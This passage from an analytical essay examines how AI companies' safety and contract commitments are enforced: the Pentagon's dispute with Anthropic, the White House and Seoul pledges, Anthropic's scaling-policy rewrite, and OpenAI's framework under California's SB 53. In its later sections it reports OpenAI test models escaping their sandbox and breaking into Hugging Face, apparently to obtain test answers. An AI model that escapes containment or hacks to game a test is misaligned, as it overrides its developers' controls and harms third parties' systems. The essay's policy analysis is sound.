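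The Pentagon gave its formal reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its negotiator. Michael complained that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, that it had become hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. The last complaint referred to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Michael counted this questioning as evidence of risk, but it was one of Anthropic's few ways to learn whether the military was respecting its limits, because the company cannot see the department's prompts.

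Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin described this as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other operational restriction. Michael's worry is still understandable, since a commander might not have time to call a company during an attack.

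### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic filed cases against both designations on 9 March. It brought the section 3252 case before Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the 2018 act go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

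Lin struck down the section 3252 designation. The statute concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could do neither once the department had a model running, so government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future update. The department had also broken its own rules, which required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, not the negotiator. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Anthropic that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them publicly, and had denied the company due process.

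On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

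The majority's concern seems to go beyond Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at oral argument Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". In Lin's court, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. The difference was that the department no longer trusted Anthropic. If unpredictability and distrust are enough, the department could probably exclude any AI supplier after a serious disagreement.

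The two rulings leave the government's measures as follows:

| Measure | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | San Francisco | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | San Francisco | Struck down |
| Designation under section 3252 | San Francisco | Struck down |
| Designation under the 2018 act | D.C. Circuit | Upheld, with a request for rehearing |

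The surviving designation supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Contractors can still use Claude for unrelated business, and civilian agencies can still buy it. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. Michael could therefore say in early September, after losing before Lin, that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, as the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported.

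The different statutes do not fully explain the split, because the two courts also disagreed about the constitutional question of whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when the legislative history points to a different kind of threat. The Civil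 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands, and the request for rehearing is the last reported step.

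### The price of using a right to refuse

Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's red lines. Lin stressed that the department may choose its suppliers and lawfully end its contracts, and her order forbids only the additional punishment. Her First Amendment reasoning relies on Anthropic's public statements, so a company that refused the same terms quietly might have a weaker claim. It could still argue that declining a contract term is not sabotage.

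The additional punishment matters because a company might give up a contract on principle but hesitate to risk much larger losses. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, so an ordinary parting would have cost it at most that much in direct revenue. It expected the full set of measures to cost several billion dollars in 2026 alone, more than ten times as much.

OpenAI would face the same laws if it terminated its contract over the protest search. Its position might be worse than Anthropic's, because Anthropic declined new terms and offered to help with a transition, whereas OpenAI would be withdrawing a working model, possibly during an operation. Such a withdrawal is much closer to the failure that worried Katsas. OpenAI would therefore have good reason to complain privately, accept an assurance and carry on. In the deterrence formula, this lowers the chance that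 anyone rules on the breach, even though the contract's wording has not changed.

Some evidence suggests that other companies have noticed. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google can defend its deal partly by arguing that refusing "any lawful purpose" language might carry significant legal and business risks. Neither source shows that a company signed out of fear, and Google had commercial reasons to sign anyway.

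The government can reply that no customer should have to rely on a supplier it distrusts, especially during a war. That is a good reason to stop buying Claude and to keep it out of weapons systems, but a much weaker reason to forbid army suppliers from using Claude in their unrelated business, which is what Hegseth first announced.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and on later amendments. The only classified-network contract among them was OpenAI's, and Biddle was still waiting for those of the other companies.

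The readable parts describe close cooperation. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and the department could brief them on its operational missions. OpenAI's 27 February contract allows its engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. These engineers might notice a breach, but their job is to help the customer use the product.

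The most disputed document is amendment P00003 to OpenAI's contract. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document, dated 6 February, accepting P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the text was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said yes.

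Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had rejected the language and the department had agreed to remove it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

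The department clearly wanted the clause, since OpenAI itself attributes the draft to the department. OpenAI accepted some version of P00003 on 6 February, but it is not established that this version contained the phrase. Bliss's denial covers only active contracts, so it could be true even if OpenAI had signed a version containing the phrase and a later amendment had replaced it. Evans went further and said that OpenAI "has never agreed" to such language. The final P00003 would show whether he is right.

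The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it, as it did with the "System Oversight" section. The hidden text could contain the same requirement in different words, or nothing like it.

The phrase is also ambiguous. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that it probably means few or no safeguards. A more innocent explanation is that commercial models refuse some legitimate government work. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model could have a very low refusal rate and still refuse to identify protesters. The clause includes no number or list of permitted refusals, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

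### What each kind of disclosure can prove

OpenAI's published extracts are probably accurate quotations, since the department has a copy of the contract and could contradict a false one. But OpenAI chose which parts to publish, so the extracts are poor evidence of how the whole contract works. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that other parts of the contract could undermine the published assurances.

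Leaks can reveal terms that a company would rather not publish, such as Google's reported duty to adjust its filters. But the source chooses what to leak, and outsiders cannot check the surrounding clauses while the contract remains classified. Leaked opinions need more caution than leaked terms. In an internal post that reached the press in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He apologised for the post's tone a day later and said it did not reflect his considered views. The leak proves that he wrote the words but adds little to what outsiders know about OpenAI's classifiers.

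Records released through a court case carry more weight because the company does not choose them. P00003 shows that they can still mislead if an agency releases the wrong version, and redactions can hide the provisions that matter. Evidence that both sides have contested in court is often better. Lin's order describes Anthropic's military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically. Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it was defending itself against a charge that it might sabotage the model, but the government had the opposite interest and did not dispute the point. This is probably the most reliable public evidence about how any of the red lines worked, and it emerged only because the relationship had collapsed.

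Resignations can show what managers told their staff in private. Alex Turner, the research scientist who had publicly criticised Google's deal, published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* on 15 July 2026. He describes months of lobbying against the contract, including a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it, but he says Google never evaluated it. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and the company then signed quietly.

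Turner gave up his job over the issue, which is a reason to take him seriously, but he was a critic of the deal and did not negotiate it. His public summary of the terms matches the press reports, though he may have learned the terms from them. His evidence is much stronger on how Google handled internal objections. An anonymous DeepMind researcher independently told Nolan that the company had never clearly told staff it was negotiating the contract or had signed it.

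Before Turner's account came out, Google responded to its internal critics by telling staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue. The anonymous researcher said the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, and Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Turner reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". In February 2025, Google had removed its explicit pledge against using AI for weapons and certain surveillance, so Hassabis could be right about the current principles even though the earlier promise was gone.

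## The White House and Seoul pledges: one text signed by many AI companies

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached a court, but the joint safety pledges that AI companies have signed at the request of governments give nobody a right to sue or inspect. The two best known are the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and neither sets a penalty for companies that break it.

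### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House text in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers (red-teaming), and to tell governments and other companies what they learned about risks. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four promises covered labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

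*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, notes that these promises did not always cover the same models. In July 2023 they applied only to models more powerful than every model then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company well behind OpenAI might have gone years without building a model that the July version covered, but the September version covered its next flagship.

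The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the commitments. A company that had lost interest in them had little reason to withdraw, because ignoring them carried no penalty.

A related promise shows that detecting a breach is of limited use without a remedy. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute could tell without inspectors, because it was waiting for the models itself, but it had no penalty to impose.

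### Scoring the signatories

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, one commitment mentions "protecting children", so one indicator is whether the company takes steps to protect children. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group then discussed any disagreements.

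The two scorers had the same documents and no stake in the answer, but they still disagreed on 24 per cent of the judgements, partly because the wording was so vague. A company judging itself could easily choose the more favourable reading each time.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best on this measure with 67 per cent each. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

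A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that keeps its weights on isolated machines and one that keeps them on a shared drive both score zero if neither publishes anything about its security. The companies had not promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they may have good reason to keep their defences secret. Some of the eleven also build few models of their own, so the promise hardly applies to them. But Wang and colleagues note that each security indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose more without making theft easier.

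The scores can also be too generous. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 per cent, but many companies received full marks because they had no audio or image models. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's 83 per cent therefore measures how much of the text its own documents addressed and is not a compliance rate.

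It is even harder to tell whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap may partly be a selection effect, with the early signatories' business practices fitting the commitments better. They recommend that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment and what they changed because of it.

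### Seoul and the self-written limit

Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the Seoul commitments. Others joined later, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, each company's main duties are to publish a safety framework, define the point at which a risk becomes "intolerable", and commit not to develop or deploy models beyond that point.

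A promise to stop is much stronger than anything in the White House text, but each company defines when it has to stop. Two signatories could keep the same pledge even if one stopped when a model could help a biology student make a known pathogen, and the other only when a model could help a government laboratory design a new one. The pledge's requirements therefore depend on each company's framework, where the company can also decide who judges whether it has reached a threshold and how easily it can change the rules.

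Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much these terms can change while the Seoul pledge stays the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause development.

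### Why Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the structure of the February rewrite and explains the reasoning behind it. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

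Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over the Pentagon contract. Although the timing looks suspicious, the person who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had been pushing for the change for about a year. They also concede that Anthropic had made it easy to believe the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it could not later abandon.

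In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all AI companies' safety pledges worthless. The Wall Street Journal's explanation is that Anthropic gave in to competitive pressure, which he considers oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic also cites competition, but emphasises the effect on safety more than the lost business.

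Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what it had promised. It had always called the policy a living document and reserved the right to amend it, so it could replace the text without breaking its own rules. But people who relied on the sentence about not training dangerous models had reason to feel misled. It is also unclear whether the new policy satisfies the Seoul pledge, which gives nobody the authority to decide.

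### One careless rival

Version 3.4 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Yes, as needed to contain the risk, while it keeps a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all rivals with such models can contain catastrophic risk | Yes, until it matches or exceeds their safety |
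| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |

The third row follows from the first two, though the policy doesn't include it as a scenario. If five rivals were careful and a sixth was careless, Anthropic would have no duty to wait, because the second promise applies only if all of them have strong safety measures. A promise to delay would also hurt Anthropic most in this situation. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

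If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that rivals create anyway, it would still have to publish an analysis of the competition. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, would also have to approve the decision. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs and interprets the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough.

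### Moving the threshold

The definition of a highly capable model also affects when Anthropic must commission an outside review. It must do so when a report covers such a model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to assess the risk.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold for automated AI research. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It replaced the threshold in the rewrite, clarified the new one in April and revised it again in July.

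A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A second test is met if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In July, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace but automated researchers brought it back to normal, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the second test would not be met.

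Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is reasonable evidence that this hasn't begun. It also published the change and the reason for it. But a company worried about reaching a threshold would have a motive to define it more narrowly, and an outsider can't easily tell that from an honest correction. The board must approve amendments but only has to consult the trust. The new text can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it, without the months of notice that treaties usually require.

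The rewritten policy is weaker on when Anthropic must stop, but it probably makes the company easier to monitor. Anthropic still promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, and it now also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

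### The case for promises that can change

Early safety rules are often wrong, and a company that could never correct them might waste effort on tests that don't improve safety. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests that left a sixfold margin between current models and dangerous capabilities. A year later, Anthropic said it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. The first policy also required testing every three months, which the company said led to rushed work.

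The same 2024 review lists four ways Anthropic fell short of the letter of its policy. The company finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without amending the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the sixfold margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

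These changes seem sensible, and few outsiders would have known about the three-day delay if Anthropic had not disclosed it. But Anthropic itself detected the lapses, judged how serious they were and loosened the rules it had failed to meet. A less honest company could have produced the same record by admitting small lapses and leaving out a large one. The evidence supports letting companies revise their rules only if outsiders are involved.

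Another argument for flexibility, which Helfer makes about treaties, is that those who fear being trapped will promise less. Anthropic's history fits this argument in part, since having an easy way out led the company to make a more demanding promise. The company also says the old policy pushed it to do safety work that it might otherwise have neglected. But Anthropic used the exit before the promise faced its hardest test, which was forcing the company to pause while rivals raced ahead. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

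A notice period might keep most of the benefits. If Anthropic had to wait six months before loosening a rule, it could still correct its mistakes, and employees, customers and lawmakers would have time to object. Urgent changes could skip the wait if an outside reviewer approved them, but reviewers are scarce. Anthropic says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for the kind of review it wants and calls its own approach an experiment.

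The newest joint pledge goes further on outside checks. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The one-page text asks for four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and independent board-level oversight, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. An evaluator might find a breach that nobody would have found under the 2023 text, but still could not impose a penalty.

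Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November, the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is evidence against critics who, according to Mowshowitz, expected Anthropic to do nothing that would much interfere with its business. Version 3.4 explicitly allows the company to pause when no rule requires it. Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic releases a new model, but not whether it is training a stronger one or using one internally.

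## OpenAI's safety framework before and after California made it enforceable

OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities, such as hacking, into two levels, High and Critical, and lists the safeguards the company will apply at each. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge agreed to produce a document of this kind, but in 2025 no American law specifically required OpenAI to follow its framework. OpenAI wrote the text, decided what it meant and could change it at any time. In the April 2025 version, it reserved the right to adjust the requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

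California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. From then on, a large developer that broke its own framework also broke the law, even if it had not changed the framework since 2025.

### What SB 53 requires and what it leaves open

The law's main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue of at least $500 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Each company must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophe means an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Companies may not make misleading statements about these risks or their compliance with their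 frameworks, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. If breaking its framework let it release a valuable product a week early, it might profit even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for one violation. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit could also hurt the company's reputation.

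The attorney general has no inspectors inside the companies, so reports from employees matter a great deal. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees who discover a breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

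SB 53 says much less about what the framework must contain:

| Subject | What the law requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Explain how it defines and assesses them | Where each threshold lies |
| Safeguards | Describe them and apply them as described | Which ones to adopt |
| Outside assessors | Describe how it uses them | How much access and influence they get |
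| Amendments | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | What to change, and when |

Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little: companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, which they can change as needed but must not violate or lie about. A company that promises less has less to violate, so SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to remove exact commitments from a framework, although customers, employees and other governments may press companies to keep them.

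A company can also split its promises between two documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. An outsider who finds that a company broke a promise in a safety policy therefore has to check whether the company published that policy as its SB 53 framework.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

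The first public argument about SB 53 began within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks by itself. It was the first model OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 per cent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor.

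The framework lists several safeguards for a model at this level, including protection against misalignment when the company uses the model on a large scale internally. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had triggered this requirement by classifying the model as High, had not put the safeguards in place, and had therefore probably violated SB 53.

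OpenAI answered this in a note in the system card, saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, so in OpenAI's view the requirement did not apply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

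Whether OpenAI had breached its framework depended almost entirely on the disputed wording, because the company had been frank about its safeguards. Its monitoring checked internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the same card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had come close to admitting a breach, while on OpenAI's reading, it had voluntarily disclosed a weakness that the framework did not yet require it to fix.

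OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale. A model that can break into a computer but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a laboratory undetected. Requiring expensive safeguards for such a model might delay useful work without making anyone much safer.

But OpenAI had no good way to tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex was that kind of model. It acknowledged that it lacked robust tests and a threshold for long-range autonomy, and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. The outside evidence was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, while the security firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of long,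 multi-stage cyber operations.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two assessments. It applied the High safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out a dangerous hacking ability, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards because it had not found enough evidence of autonomous ability. If it had used the hacking standard for both, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading of the framework.

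When the model came out, only OpenAI's interpretation of the framework counted, because its leadership and the Safety Advisory Group could release the model without asking California what the framework meant. The attorney general could later review that decision and bring a case, in which a judge would have the final say. OpenAI might then have trouble proving an intention it had never published. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it could protect OpenAI's public claim that it was complying, but not a failure to follow the framework.

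The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. This would have been easy, since SB 53 let the company amend its framework the day before and publish its reasons within 30 days. Readers would then have known that OpenAI had changed a safety rule. In its system card note, OpenAI instead presented the narrower rule as what it had meant all along.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI nine months later, but over other events.

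### Was the July model "Critical"?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, including an unreleased one, could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing.

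The question was now whether the unreleased model had passed High and reached Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

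*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Calvin and Johnston, who both thought the model seemed to qualify. It had worked for days and used previously unknown flaws. Johnston conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because the first test refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and might require something more serious, such as control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI could also have argued that Hugging Face was not well defended.

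OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. If OpenAI had said the models were Critical, its promise to halt development would have applied. SB 53 forbids misleading public statements about how a company manages serious risks, and that rule would have covered a denial.

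The attack also weakened the defence OpenAI gave in February, because the models had operated independently for days, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

Nolan calls the framework voluntary in her July article but describes its commitments as legally binding in her February article. OpenAI chose what the framework contains, but SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If the unreleased model was Critical and OpenAI kept developing it without specifying the safeguards, the attorney general could have sought a penalty.

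In August, less than a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security controls. The pause is decent evidence that the framework affected what OpenAI did, and the company said such safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI promises in the framework to halt further development, and it reported pausing only some of the work. Outsiders could not tell whether the rest counted as development.

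SB 53's incident reports did not fill that gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger. These reports go to the state, not the public. KQED concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm and happened during a safety evaluation.

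The second of those reasons is less certain than the first. The statute also covers some models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the state could argue that the exception did not cover a model getting around OpenAI's own controls. But the state would also have to show that the behaviour revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

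OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and by setting stricter security requirements. These rules would limit some of OpenAI's choices and raise costs for smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might be necessary anyway.

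### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco.

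The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls OpenAI's public statements about monitoring and testing misleading. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it, and broke its own internal policies.

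That last allegation resembles a claim under SB 53, but the complaint's cover names two other laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the part of the Civil Code that lets the state act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. A forum user's summary of the claims (Vinyas, 2026, *Vinyas's Shortform*) does not list SB 53 either. According to Vinyas, Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public, that developing such capable models without matching safeguards was unfair, and that the break-ins obstructed other people's use of their property.

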